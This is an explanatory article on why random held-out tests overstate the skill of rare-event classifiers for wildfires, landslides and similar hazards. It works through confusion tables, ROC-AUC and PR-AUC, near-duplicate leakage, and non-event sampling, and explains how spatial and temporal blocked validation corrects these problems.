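# Why held-out tests overstate rare-event classifiers in geoscience, and how spatial and temporal blocked validation corrects them

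## Rare events, classifiers and the scores used to judge them

Geoscientists use classifiers to predict rare, destructive events such as wildfires, landslides and aftershocks. A classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that learns from past cases with known outcomes to sort cases into classes, here "event" and "no event". To test it, researchers keep some of the past cases out of training, run the model on them and count its mistakes. This held-out test is standard throughout machine learning, but in geoscience it often gives a better result than the model later achieves in use, because the held-out cases tend to come from the same places, seasons and events as the training cases. The usual remedy is blocked validation, in which researchers hold out whole patches of ground, years or regions instead of single cases.

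### From a map to a warning

To predict wildfires daily, a forecaster divides a region into square grid cells and treats each cell on each day as one unit, a cell-day. Every past cell-day has a label, 1 for fire and 0 for no fire, and a list of predictors such as temperature, wind, rainfall, vegetation and distance to the nearest road. The model learns from these and then gives each new cell-day a score, usually between 0 and 1. It issues a warning for every cell-day that scores at or above a set threshold, such as 0.5. Models of other hazards use the same scheme with different units. A landslide model may score patches of slope with no date attached, and an aftershock model may score blocks of crust in the months after a large earthquake.

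Wildfire datasets define a positive label in different ways. *Quantum-Assisted Optimization Guided by Machine-Learned Risk Maps for Aerial Surveillance Routing* (2026), which plans drone patrols over Québec, labels a cell 1 if at least one fire occurs there the following day. *IberFire* (Ercibengoa Calvo, Gómez-Omella and Goienetxea Urkizu, 2025), a dataset for Spain, labels every 1 km cell that overlaps a burned area as positive on every day from the fire's start to its end. It leaves out fires of 5 hectares or less, on the reasoning that a fire that stays small is evidence of low danger. Under this rule, a single large fire produces many positive cell-days. Two successive Spanish fires in 2022 burned more than 60,000 hectares in total, which gives at least 600 positive cell-days.

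Even so, positives are scarce. The prevalence is the share of units in which the event happens. The Québec grid has quarter-degree cells, about 28 km from north to south, and covers March to December from 2010 to 2021. Of its 4,560,732 cell-days, 5,486 have a fire the next day, a prevalence of 0.12%, or about one in 830. (The paper prints 0.0012%, which is the fraction with a percent sign added by mistake.) *Guidelines for effective evaluation and comparison of wildland fire occurrence prediction models* (Phelps and Woolford, 2021) reports 550 cell-days with a human-caused fire among more than 900,000 on a 10 km grid of the Lac La Biche area of Alberta. IberFire has 70,476 fire cell-days for 2008 to 2023. Its 1 km grid covers mainland Spain and the Balearic Islands, roughly half a million square kilometres, so roughly one cell-day in 40,000 has a fire.

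Prevalence therefore depends on cell size and the labelling rule as well as on how often the land burns. It also varies from year to year. The test data in *PyroAdapt* (2026), a study of adapting fire models to changing conditions, contain 92 fire cell-days in 2019, 540 in 2020 and 363 in 2021, out of about 3,285 cell-days each year.

### The confusion table and Finley's tornadoes

Once a threshold has turned scores into warnings, each cell-day falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is an event that the model flagged, and a false negative (FN) is an event that it missed. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a cell-day with no event and no warning. The two-by-two table of these counts is called the confusion table, and nearly every score in this field is calculated from it.

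The classic worked example is older than computers. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, as a rule twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (TP) | 72 (FP) | 100 |
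| No tornado forecast | 23 (FN) | 2,680 (TN) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, now called accuracy, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. Accuracy counts a correct forecast of no tornado the same as a correct forecast of a tornado, and occasions without tornadoes outnumbered those with them by 54 to 1.

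Accuracy can still mislead when events are rare. In the fire-spread benchmark used in *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026), about 1% of the map pixels are on fire the next day, so a model that never predicts fire exceeds 99% accuracy. Phelps and Woolford compared five models on five Alberta fire seasons that the models had not seen. A simple regression on one measure of fine-fuel dryness had the highest accuracy because it predicted no fires.

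The scores that replaced accuracy leave out one or more of the four boxes, and each answers a narrower question:

| Score | Formula | What it measures | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real events that the model flags | 28/51 = 0.55 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged units in which the event happens | 28/100 = 0.28 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of non-events that the model flags | 72/2,752 = 0.026 |
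| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Balance of precision and recall (their harmonic mean) | 56/151 = 0.37 |

Finley caught slightly more than half of the tornadoes, and 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms. Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8% of the occasions, so warnings issued at random would have had a precision of about 0.018. His precision was 0.28, about fifteen times that. This shows that his forecasts had skill, although accuracy was the wrong measure of it.

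Within months, Finley's critics had devised most of the scores used today. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed recall minus the false positive rate, which gives Finley 0.52. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle multiplied precision by recall and subtracted the amount expected by chance. *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from the Australian weather-research centre CAWCR, explains that Peirce's score is weak for rare events because correct "no" forecasts far outnumber everything else in the table, so the false positive rate shrinks towards zero and the score approaches recall.

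The same arithmetic matters far more on a modern fire grid. The Québec team trained a model on 2010 to 2020 and ran it on all of 2021, which had 575 cell-days with fire and 379,137 without. At a threshold of 0.5, the model caught 83% of the fires and had an accuracy of 73%, which implies about 480 hits and roughly 100,000 false alarms. Precision was therefore about half of one percent, even though the false positive rate was only about 0.27. Flagged cells burned around three times as often as the average cell, so the warnings carried some information, but more than 99 in 100 were false alarms. Precision has to be read alongside prevalence because it falls as events get rarer, even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

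Two choices that papers often mention only in passing can change all these numbers. One is how close a warning must come to count as a hit. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, held one model's output for California fixed and changed only this matching rule. F1 was 0.5% when a warning had to be in the same 5 km cell and at the same time as the fire, 30% when it could be up to eight cells away, and 59% when it could also be off by a few time steps.

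The other choice is how to average. Pooled recall combines the burning cells from all days, so a few days with very large fires can dominate it. Alvi, Costa Saura and Epicoco (2026), in *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models*, computed recall separately for each of 103 fire days in and around Greece. Their best model had a median daily recall of 0.92, but its recall was 0.77 or lower on two days in five.

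### Scores that need no threshold

A confusion table describes a model at one threshold, and the choice of threshold is partly subjective. Some teams leave it at 0.5, and others pick the value that gave the best F1 on earlier data. Phelps and Woolford object to relying on any single threshold when a model is used to advise a fire manager. A grid cell just below the threshold and one just above it carry practically the same risk, yet the table counts only the second as a predicted event. Two models with very different probabilities can also produce the same table.

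The alternative is to try every threshold. Start above the highest score, so that the model flags nothing, and lower the threshold step by step until it flags everything. At each step, plot recall against the false positive rate. The points trace the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve, and the area under it is the ROC-AUC. The area has a handy meaning, since it equals the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event:

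ROC-AUC = (pairs in which the event scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (events × non-events)

A model that scores at random has a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has 1. The precision-recall curve is also drawn by lowering the threshold, but it plots precision against recall, and the area under it is the PR-AUC. A common way to calculate the PR-AUC is to average the precision measured each time the falling threshold picks up another event.

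Suppose a model ranks ten cell-days by predicted fire risk, and the two that had fires rank first and fourth. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a fire and a non-fire. The first fire ranks above all eight non-fires and the second ranks above six, so ROC-AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Precision is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the first fire and 2/4 when it reaches the second, so PR-AUC, their average, is 0.75.

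The chance level for PR-AUC is the prevalence, which is 0.2 in this example. A model that scores at random selects events and non-events in proportion to how often they occur, so its precision stays close to the prevalence at every threshold. This makes PR-AUC hard to compare across datasets with different prevalences. In the PyroAdapt data, a PR-AUC of 0.16 is chance level for 2020 but nearly six times chance level for 2019.

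Within one dataset, though, PR-AUC can differ widely between models whose ROC-AUC is nearly the same. On the Alberta test seasons, which kept fires at their true rarity, Phelps and Woolford found that the best model's ROC-AUC was 24% above the worst model's, while the gap in PR-AUC was 795%. Between a random forest and a neural network, the gaps were 1.5% and 69%. The false positive rate divides false alarms by the total number of quiet cell-days. When there are hundreds of thousands of these, thousands of extra false alarms hardly move the ROC curve, but they quickly lower precision. Pádua, Levada and Valente (2026), in *A Retrospective Benchmark of Spatiotemporal Covariates for Daily Active-Fire Detection*, accordingly make PR-AUC their main score and keep ROC-AUC as a second check. Both scores depend only on how a model ranks cases. If a model doubled every probability it gave, neither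 score would change, so neither can be used to check whether a stated 2% risk really means 2%.

### Splitting by lot, and what the model will meet

All of these scores require test cases, which researchers most often choose with a random split. They assign each cell-day to the training or test data at random, often in a ratio of about 80 to 20, regardless of its location, its date or the fire it belongs to. They then train the model on the larger part and score it on the smaller.

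Cross-validation with k folds makes fuller use of the data, which is valuable when there are only a few hundred events. The researcher shuffles the units, divides them into k equal groups (usually five or ten), trains the model on all but one group and tests it on the group left out. The researcher repeats this until every group has been the test set exactly once, then reports the average of the k results. The spread among those results gives a rough idea of how much the score depends on the random split.

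Both procedures assume that a test unit is a new draw from the distribution the model will be used on. This is nearly true for a factory that tests bolts from a single production line, because tomorrow's bolts will be much like today's, and testing one bolt gives little information about another beyond what the whole batch gives. According to Phelps and Woolford, a test of a fire model is useful only if the test data match what the model will encounter in practice.

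What a model will encounter depends on its deployment, meaning the places and dates for which people will use it. It may fill gaps between known sites. For example, a survey team has mapped the landslides on some slopes of a district, and the planning office wants an estimate for the slopes in between, which share the same rock and storms.

Fire managers more often apply a model to the next season in the same place, where the weather and vegetation change but the terrain does not. The drone patrols in Québec would need a forecast of tomorrow's risk for cells whose fire history is already in the training data. Alvi and colleagues intend their model for the same use by civil-protection agencies, so they train it on data from 2009 to 2018 and test it on data from 2020 and 2021.

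An agency may also use the model in a region that supplied no training data. If it has few fire records of its own, it has little choice but to borrow a model from elsewhere. Most open fire datasets cover the United States or the Mediterranean, and models built on such data often fail in boreal forest. This is part of why *BCWildfire* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 25 years of daily data for British Columbia.

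Real projects can fall between these cases. Pádua and colleagues train a model on savanna in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais and test it in two state parks there. They exclude both parks and their buffer zones from training. The parks are new to the model but lie in the same state and the same kind of savanna, so the test is harder than filling a gap and easier than moving to another region. A random split gives an agency the same score whichever of these uses it plans.

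The comparison with bolts also fails because the values in one cell are a good guide to those in neighbouring cells. Nearby places tend to have similar values, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Two adjoining 1 km cells on the same August afternoon will have almost the same temperature, humidity and vegetation, whereas two cells 300 km apart may have very little in common.

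## How test samples close to the training data raise the scores

A wildfire burns neighbouring cells together, so a fire dataset contains clumps of very similar positives. Suppose a fire burns 30 one-kilometre cells over two days. Under IberFire's labelling rule it adds 60 positive cell-days, all from the same hillsides, the same dry spell and nearly the same wind. A random 80/20 split puts about 48 of them in the training set and 12 in the test set, so the model is tested on a fire it has already trained on.

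Each of those 12 is a near-duplicate, meaning a test unit so close in space, time or event to a training unit that it is hardly new to the model. Pádua and colleagues warn that a random split can put nearby dates from one dry season in both the training and test sets. A single fire can produce smoke for months and supply many overlapping time windows. For this reason, *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), a study of smoke forecasts, keeps all the windows from one episode together.

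### How often a test pixel has a twin

In five-fold cross-validation, take one test pixel from a fire of n pixels. Each of the other n − 1 pixels has a 0.2 chance of falling in the same group and a 0.8 chance of falling in the training data. The test pixel has no partner in training only if all the others landed in its own group, so

chance of at least one near-duplicate in training = 1 − 0.2^(n − 1)

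| Pixels in the fire | Chance that a given test pixel has a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 5 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.99995% |

Using more folds makes this worse. With ten folds, when one pixel of a two-pixel fire is in the test set, the other has a 90% chance of being in the training data. If the researcher leaves out one pixel at a time, the chance is 100%.

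Large fires also supply most of the positive pixels. If nine fires cover one pixel each and a tenth covers 91, then 91% of the positive pixels have near-duplicates because they belong to the large fire, even though the other nine fires have none.

### How a model recognises the place

A near-duplicate raises the score only if the model can use it, as flexible models can. A decision tree splits the training cells with a series of yes-or-no questions about their predictors, such as whether the elevation exceeds 610 m, until each final group is nearly all fire or all non-fire. With a few dozen predictors, six or seven questions may be enough to isolate the cells of one fire, such as those 610 to 640 m up, on a slope of 14 to 18 degrees, about 2 km from a road, in air of a certain dryness. A test pixel from the same fire meets all of these conditions, so it lands in the same group and is rated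 likely to burn, even if the slope and the road had no bearing on the fire. Random forests and boosted trees combine hundreds of such trees and can isolate many fires this way. Logistic regression has a single weight per predictor for the whole map, so it has much less room to do this.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a point's value from the training points with the most similar predictors. Those points tend to lie close by. Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, used such a model to predict how easily water passes through Finnish soils and how badly forest harvesters damage the ground. Ordinary cross-validation gave results up to 40% more optimistic than a version that removed training points within a set distance of the test points. Having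 less training data could lower the score by itself, so the researchers also removed the same number of training points at random, and the loss was negligible by comparison.

Coarse weather data make it even easier for a model to learn where a sample comes from. In *Assessment of spatial autocorrelation and scalability in fine-scale wildfire random forest prediction*, Pascolini-Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2025) modelled burn severity, a continuous measure of damage to soil and vegetation, in eight New Mexico fires. They divided the land into 1.97 million pixels of 70 m, trained a random forest on a random half and tested it on the other half. R² was 0.77, on a scale from 0, when the predictions have no relation to the measured values, to 1, when they match perfectly. The most important predictor was the dryness of the air in the week before each fire. This came from a 4 km weather grid,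 so more than 3,000 neighbouring pixels had exactly the same value, which was almost enough to identify the fire.

Other results from the study fit this reading. Terrain alone gave an R² of 0.03 and weather alone 0.46, but the two together gave 0.64. The jump could come from a real interaction between terrain and weather, or from a model that identifies the fire by its weather and then the pixel by its elevation. The test on unseen fires favours the second explanation. When Pascolini-Campbell and colleagues trained on four fires and predicted the other four, the severity model had very low accuracy. For the easier task of telling burned from unburned pixels, they had to drop weather and terrain to get a usable result.

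They tested for an effect of spatial autocorrelation by thinning the data until the remaining pixels were 1,120 m apart. With the number of training pixels held constant, R² fell only from 0.62 to 0.60, and they concluded that the size of the training set mattered more than autocorrelation. But they still split the thinned pixels at random, so a test pixel still had neighbours from its own fire about a kilometre away, and around a dozen pixels still shared each weather value. Because near-duplicates remained at every spacing, the check could not measure how much they raised the scores.

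A model can also identify a place from its fixed properties. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) predicted storm outages for counties along the US East Coast on 28 dates with widespread power cuts. Over 20 random splits, R² for the share of customers without power averaged 0.44, with a margin of only 0.01. Every split put data from the same storms in both the training and test sets, so this consistency doesn't show how well the model would predict a new storm.

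When Essus and colleagues added tree density to their model, R² for the number of customers without power rose from 0.32 to 0.36, which is within the margin of error. Tree density stays the same in a county from one storm to the next, and they think the rise comes from the model using it to identify the county, and with it the size of the population. When they held out whole storm dates, no model predicted customer numbers meaningfully better than a constant guess. That guess was the average of the test data, which a forecaster would not have in advance, so the comparison slightly understates the models' skill.

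If a model uses predictors to identify locations, its rankings of which predictors matter also become unreliable. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026), a study of cameras that help farm vehicles judge the ground ahead, describes an example from Meyer and colleagues in which location variables dominated a random forest's importance ranking. When Meyer and colleagues selected variables with spatially blocked tests, the location variables hurt the model's performance.

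### What near-duplicates do to recall, precision and ROC-AUC

Let s be the share of test events that have a near-duplicate in training. Let r_dup be the model's recall on those events and r_new its recall on events with no near-duplicate. The recall that the researcher measures is the weighted average:

measured recall = s × r_dup + (1 − s) × r_new

If s = 0.9, r_dup = 0.95 and r_new = 0.40, measured recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, although the model finds only 40% of the fires it has seen no part of. The share of 0.9 comes from the example of ten fires, but the two recall values are invented.

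If the false positive rate stays the same, precision falls when recall falls. Consider a million cell-days, of which 1,000 (0.1%) have a fire. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model raises 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 cell-days without fire. With a recall of 0.895 it makes 895 hits, so precision is 895 / 10,885, or 8.2%. With a recall of 0.40 it makes 400 hits, so precision is 400 / 10,390, or 3.8%. A manager who relied on a test recall of 0.895 would expect about one warning in 12 to be right, but if the recall in use were 0.40, only about one in 26 would be.

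The formula also shows how little the measured score depends on new fires. With s = 0.9 and r_dup = 0.95, a model that misses every new fire still scores 0.855, and one that catches every new fire scores 0.955, a difference of only 0.1.

This can make a researcher choose the wrong model. Suppose a second, simpler model has a recall of 0.80 on near-duplicates and 0.60 on new fires. Its measured recall is 0.78, so the researcher would choose the first model, which scores 0.895, even though the second would find 50% more fires in a new season. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) write in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* that model selection will favour overly complex models when the test data are not independent of the training data.

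ROC-AUC splits in the same way as long as the non-events stay fixed. It is the average, over all test events, of the share of non-events that each event outranks, and an average over two groups is the weighted average of the group averages:

measured ROC-AUC = s × A_dup + (1 − s) × A_new

Here A_dup is the chance that an event with a near-duplicate in the training data outranks a random non-event, and A_new is the same chance for a new event. If A_dup is 0.99, A_new is 0.75 and 90% of the test events have near-duplicates, the measured ROC-AUC is 0.966. PR-AUC is not a weighted average of this kind, because the precision at each event depends on how many other events rank above it. Near-duplicates mostly rank near the top, so they count as true positives in the precision at a new event further down. That precision is therefore higher than it would be in a test of new events only.

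Subtracting r_new from measured recall gives the size of the error:

inflation of recall = s × (r_dup − r_new)

A model that does about equally well on near-duplicates and on new events will therefore have an accurate score even if s is close to 1. This may explain why the gap between random and spatially blocked tests varies so much between studies. In 2022, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) detects wildfire occurrence in the Mediterranean countries* compared the two for a wildfire classifier in southern Europe. Its unblocked score was the out-of-bag score, for which each tree predicts the cases left out of its random training sample. From out-of-bag to blocked testing, recall fell from 82.5% to 78.7%, precision from 53.7% to 50.9%, and ROC-AUC from 0.841 to 0.813. The uncertainty ranges of the recall scores overlap.

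*Increasing landslide susceptibility and intensity under climate change for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 under random cross-validation and 0.84 to 0.85 under spatial cross-validation. The drop was larger, from 0.921 to 0.753, in *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (2026), a study of buildings destroyed in the 2025 Palisades Fire. Random splits probably give a high s in all three studies, so the drops must differ mostly because of how much each model gained from recognising places and how the blocked tests were set up.

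### Why rare events suffer more

Rare-event data tend to contain a few separate events with many units each. Mitra, Narimani and Farajpoor (2026), in *A Sentinel-2 benchmark dataset for deep-learning active-fire segmentation*, compiled satellite images in which a model has to mark the burning pixels. Only 0.0766% of the pixels show fire, but that is still 431,427 pixels. They come from 25 fires, an average of about 17,000 pixels per fire, and many show the same ground on different dates. Mitra and colleagues therefore assign each whole fire to training, validation or test. If they had split the pixels at random, nearly every test pixel would have had thousands of pixels from the same fire in the training set. The test set's 71,451 fire pixels come from only four fires, so its effective sample size is far smaller than the pixel count.

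Memorising is also easier when events are few. To separate the fire pixels of 25 fires from everything else, a model needs rules for only 25 small regions, and very little in the training data contradicts a rule that fits one hillside on one date. If thousands of separate fires had burned in all kinds of terrain, memorising where and when each one burned would be a much less efficient way to fit the data, and the model would gain more from learning how fire relates to drought and wind in general.

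When events are rare, inflated recall also inflates precision. If false alarms far outnumber hits, precision is roughly proportional to recall, which is why it more than halved in the example above. If half of all cell-days had fires, the same two recall values and the same false positive rate would give nearly the same precision, 98.9% and 97.6%.

Non-events have near-duplicates of their own. An irrigated field that never burns enters a daily dataset thousands of times, and a random split puts most of those days into training. The model learns the field's address and gives it a low score in the test, which lowers the false positive rate. If t is the share of non-events with a near-duplicate in training,

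measured false positive rate = t × f_dup + (1 − t) × f_new

where f_dup and f_new are the false positive rates on non-events with and without near-duplicates. The 1% in the example could consist of 0.5% on familiar non-events and 5.5% on new ones, with t = 0.9. In places that were new to the model, the million cell-days would then produce about 55,000 false alarms and 400 hits. Precision would be 0.7%, against the 8.2% from the random split. How much of this applies in practice depends on the deployment. An agency that forecasts next summer for the same district will meet the same irrigated field again, but it will not meet last summer's fires again.

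### The forest-biomass demonstration

The classic demonstration of this mechanism is *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020). The study models aboveground biomass, the mass of trees per hectare. Biomass is a continuous quantity, so there are no events, recall or precision. Two reference maps of biomass both had good test scores, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues suspected that the tests were at fault. They followed the usual method for such maps, but with exceptionally rich ground data from inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries, which gave 28,225 forest pixels of 1 km after filtering. They trained a random forest to predict biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

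Under random ten-fold cross-validation, the biomass model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the average biomass. But biomass in one pixel resembles biomass in others up to about 120 km away, so every test pixel had many similar neighbours in the training data. Ploton and colleagues then grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each no more than 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the training average everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

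They also tested single pixels with a buffer, a zone around the test pixel from which they took no training data, to see how skill faded with distance. They widened the buffer in steps of 10 km up to 150 km and trained a new model each time, 16,000 models in all. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, around 0.15 when the nearest training pixel was about 50 km away, and practically nil beyond 100 km.

A buffer might also lower the score by removing every training pixel with a similar climate, which would force the model to extrapolate. To guard against this, Ploton and colleagues applied the widest buffer around each candidate test pixel and checked that the pixel's satellite and environmental values still lay within the range of the remaining training data. If the values fell outside that range, they drew another pixel. Combinations of values could still have been new to the model, but after this check,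 extrapolation is unlikely to explain a fall this steep.

They then trained a random forest on latitude and longitude alone. It did about as well as the model with all 36 predictors, and its scores fell in the same way as the buffer grew. They also predicted each pixel's coordinates from its satellite and environmental values. Trained on only 500 pixels, this model was typically off by about 25 km. Since biomass stays similar over more than 100 km, knowing a pixel's position to within 25 km is enough for a good guess at its biomass.

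The coordinates-only result alone would not show whether the random forest had learned how forests respond to rainfall. When training pixels surround every test pixel, good interpolation from location can match a model that has learned this response. The loss of skill with distance decides the question, because a real relationship between rainfall and biomass should still help prediction somewhat 100 km away. Ploton and colleagues found overfitting less obvious when they fitted linear models to the same data, as one would expect if the random forest was memorizing locations.

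The coordinates-only check was repeated on a published global map of nematodes (tiny soil worms). The original model used 73 predictors and had an R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation. A model using only coordinates had an R² of 0.8.

A wildfire team can run the same check by training a copy of its model on only latitude, longitude and date, then scoring it on the same random split. If the copy scores close to the full model, the split score is no evidence that the weather and vegetation predictors work. The size of the drop in the biomass study is not a reliable estimate for fires, because biomass barely changes from day to day, while a fire model uses daily weather, which can cause fires as well as identify a particular afternoon.

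### Why checking the residuals did not reveal the problem

To detect spatial autocorrelation, researchers often check a model's residuals, the differences between observed and predicted values. If neighbouring residuals resemble each other, the model has missed something that varies from place to place, and there are standard statistical corrections for this. Ploton and colleagues found no spatial pattern in the residuals from their random split. The forest model had used its predictors as a substitute for location and had already reproduced the regional pattern of biomass, leaving only noise in the residuals, so a researcher who relied on this check would have accepted the model.

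Roberts and colleagues had described this problem three years earlier. They distinguish two problems that spatial structure can cause. It can leave the residuals correlated, which violates an assumption of ordinary regression. It can also lead a model to overfit by attributing the spatial pattern to a predictor that did not cause it but happens to vary over the same area. Overfitting removes the correlation from the residuals, so it hides the sign that researchers look for.

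Roberts and colleagues give the example of a lizard that spread through an archipelago from a single island. Neighbouring islands have similar populations because of this history, and also have similar climates. A model that predicts the lizard from climate will fit well even if climate is irrelevant to the animal, and it will fail on an archipelago with a different history. They therefore recommend blocked cross-validation wherever the data have such structure, even if the residuals show no correlation.

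### Near-duplicates and predictors from after the event

A plainer error, separate from near-duplicates, is to include a predictor that contains information from after the event. *Mesogeos* (2023), a public collection of daily wildfire data for the Mediterranean, stores burned areas and ignitions as variables next to the weather and vegetation. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, found that the Mesogeos files for forecasting fire danger include a column on burned area that is above zero for every test case with a fire and zero for every case without one. Ranking the test cases by this column alone gives a PR-AUC of 1.000. The published baseline models leave the column out, so it does not affect their scores, but a model given the whole file would get a very high score that is worthless as a measure of forecasting skill.

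When a column identifies fires perfectly, the remedy is to delete it. Blocked validation would not help, because the column works just as well in a region or year the model has never seen. Near-duplicate rows call for blocked validation instead. Elevation, dryness and distance to a road are all available before a fire starts, and a researcher can justify using each of them. The problem is that similar rows end up in both the training and test sets, and deleting predictors one by one will not find it.

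*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, classifies these errors as separate types of leakage, in which a model has information during testing that it would lack in real use. One type is the use of illegitimate predictors. Another is exact copies shared by the training and test data, which can arise when a researcher duplicates rare events to balance the data before splitting it. A third is dependence between training and test samples, which is not leakage if the scientific claim concerns cases with the same dependence. For example, a planning office that fills gaps between mapped slopes will always have mapped neighbours to draw on, so near neighbours in the training data are part of its task. They are leakage for an agency that wants to predict where next summer's fires will start.

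## How the choice of non-events raises the scores

Fire archives record where and when land burned, but none lists the places that did not burn. Researchers have to choose these non-events themselves from nearly every cell-day on the map. How many they choose, and from which places and times, can change the scores a great deal. Blocked validation doesn't correct this, because it only determines which units go into training and which into the test.

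### Why researchers sample non-events

One reason researchers keep only some of the non-events is storage. IberFire's grid of Spain alone has almost three billion cell-days, and satellite images take up far more space than weather records. In *CanadaFireSat*, Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2025) forecast fires across Canada from images with 10 m pixels. They could not store images of the whole country for eight years, so they collected squares 2.64 km wide and picked two non-fire squares for every fire square, to match the balance of earlier fire datasets. After they dropped squares with too few clear images, 39% of their samples contained a fire.

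The other reason is that, if one example in 40,000 is a fire, a model can reach a very low training error by never predicting one. Many teams therefore undersample, keeping all the fires and only a fraction of the non-fires. Caron, Noura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Fire-Zone Segmentation for Improved Short-Term Wildfire Prediction*, warn that kilometre-scale grids have so many fire-free cells that undersampling becomes necessary, and that this biases the validation scores.

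The simplest way to choose non-fires is to draw as many random points as there are fires. *From Background to Benchmark* (Bonakdari, Zaji and colleagues, 2026) lists several other methods, including uniform grids, minimum distances from fires and sampling by type of environment. Some teams draw non-fires only from places that burned at some time in the study period. This excludes lakes, but a forecaster could not apply the same filter, because nobody knows in advance which places will burn.

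For training, Pádua and colleagues draw ten non-fires per fire from the savanna of Minas Gerais between May and October, excluding towns, mines and water. Each non-fire must also lie more than 3 km from any fire on the same day. An exclusion zone like this is reasonable because a satellite may miss part of the burning ground, which makes the labels near a fire doubtful. But the cells just outside a fire have almost the same weather and vegetation as the cells inside it, so they are the hardest to classify. Leaving them out of a test lowers the false positive rate, but a fire manager's daily map will still include them.

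### How the share of events sets the precision

Suppose a test has N units and a share p of them are events, so p is the prevalence. The model flags a share TPR of the events (its recall) and a share FPR of the non-events (its false positive rate). It therefore makes N × p × TPR hits and N × (1 − p) × FPR false alarms. Precision is hits divided by all warnings, and N cancels:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

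Recall is measured only on events and the false positive rate only on non-events, so adding more non-events of the same kind changes neither. It does lower p, the share of events in the test set, which lowers the precision. For a given recall and false positive rate, the precision therefore depends on how many non-events the researcher includes.

Cheerala, Chirukuri and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Wildfire Susceptibility from Remote Sensing Using Random Forests and SHAP*, give a clear example. They mapped fire risk in California with a random forest, using satellite fire detections from June to October 2025 and an equal number of random non-fire points. Their test results for forest were:

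| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,874 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 836 |

Recall is 0.997 (1,874/1,879), precision is 0.93 (1,874/2,014), and the false positive rate is 0.143 (140/976). Fires make up 66% of these test points instead of half, perhaps because many random points fell on land that was neither forest nor grassland.

Now apply the same rates to a million cell-days of which 0.1% have a fire. The model catches 997 of the 1,000 fires and raises about 143,300 false alarms, so its precision is about 0.7%. The grassland model had a recall of 0.985 and a false positive rate of 0.065, and its precision falls almost as far:

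| Share of units with a fire | Precision, forest | Precision, grassland |
|---|---|---|
| As tested (66% and 56%) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.015 |

For half of the forest warnings to be right at a prevalence of 0.1%, the false positive rate would also have to be about 0.1%, which is about one false alarm in a test with 976 non-fires. A model with three times that rate would raise about three false alarms for every hit in real use, but in this test it would raise only about three instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

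### A high PR-AUC with almost no skill

The calculation for 0.1% assumes that the model's recall and false positive rate would stay the same in use. Cheerala and colleagues also tested this assumption by training the model on coastal and northern districts of California and scoring it on inland, Sierra and central districts. ROC-AUC fell from 0.997 to about 0.62 for forest and from 0.996 to about 0.54 for grassland.

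These figures come from the results table, but the paper's text gives 0.658 and 0.521 for the same test. The table labels one row a "temporal split" with the note "region-transfer test" and another a "spatial split" with the note "training performance", so it's unclear which numbers belong to the held-out districts and which to a separate test that used 2024 data for training and 2025 data for scoring. On either reading, the forest model had weak skill and the grassland model almost none.

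PR-AUC barely reflected the failure. It was between 0.82 and 0.84 for both kinds of land, but the chance level was also high. Fires made up 74% of the forest test points and 81% of the grassland points, so a model that scored points at random would have a PR-AUC of about 0.74 on forest and 0.81 on grassland. Cheerala and colleagues give this explanation, although their abstract cites a PR-AUC of 0.84 as evidence that the forest model generalises better over time.

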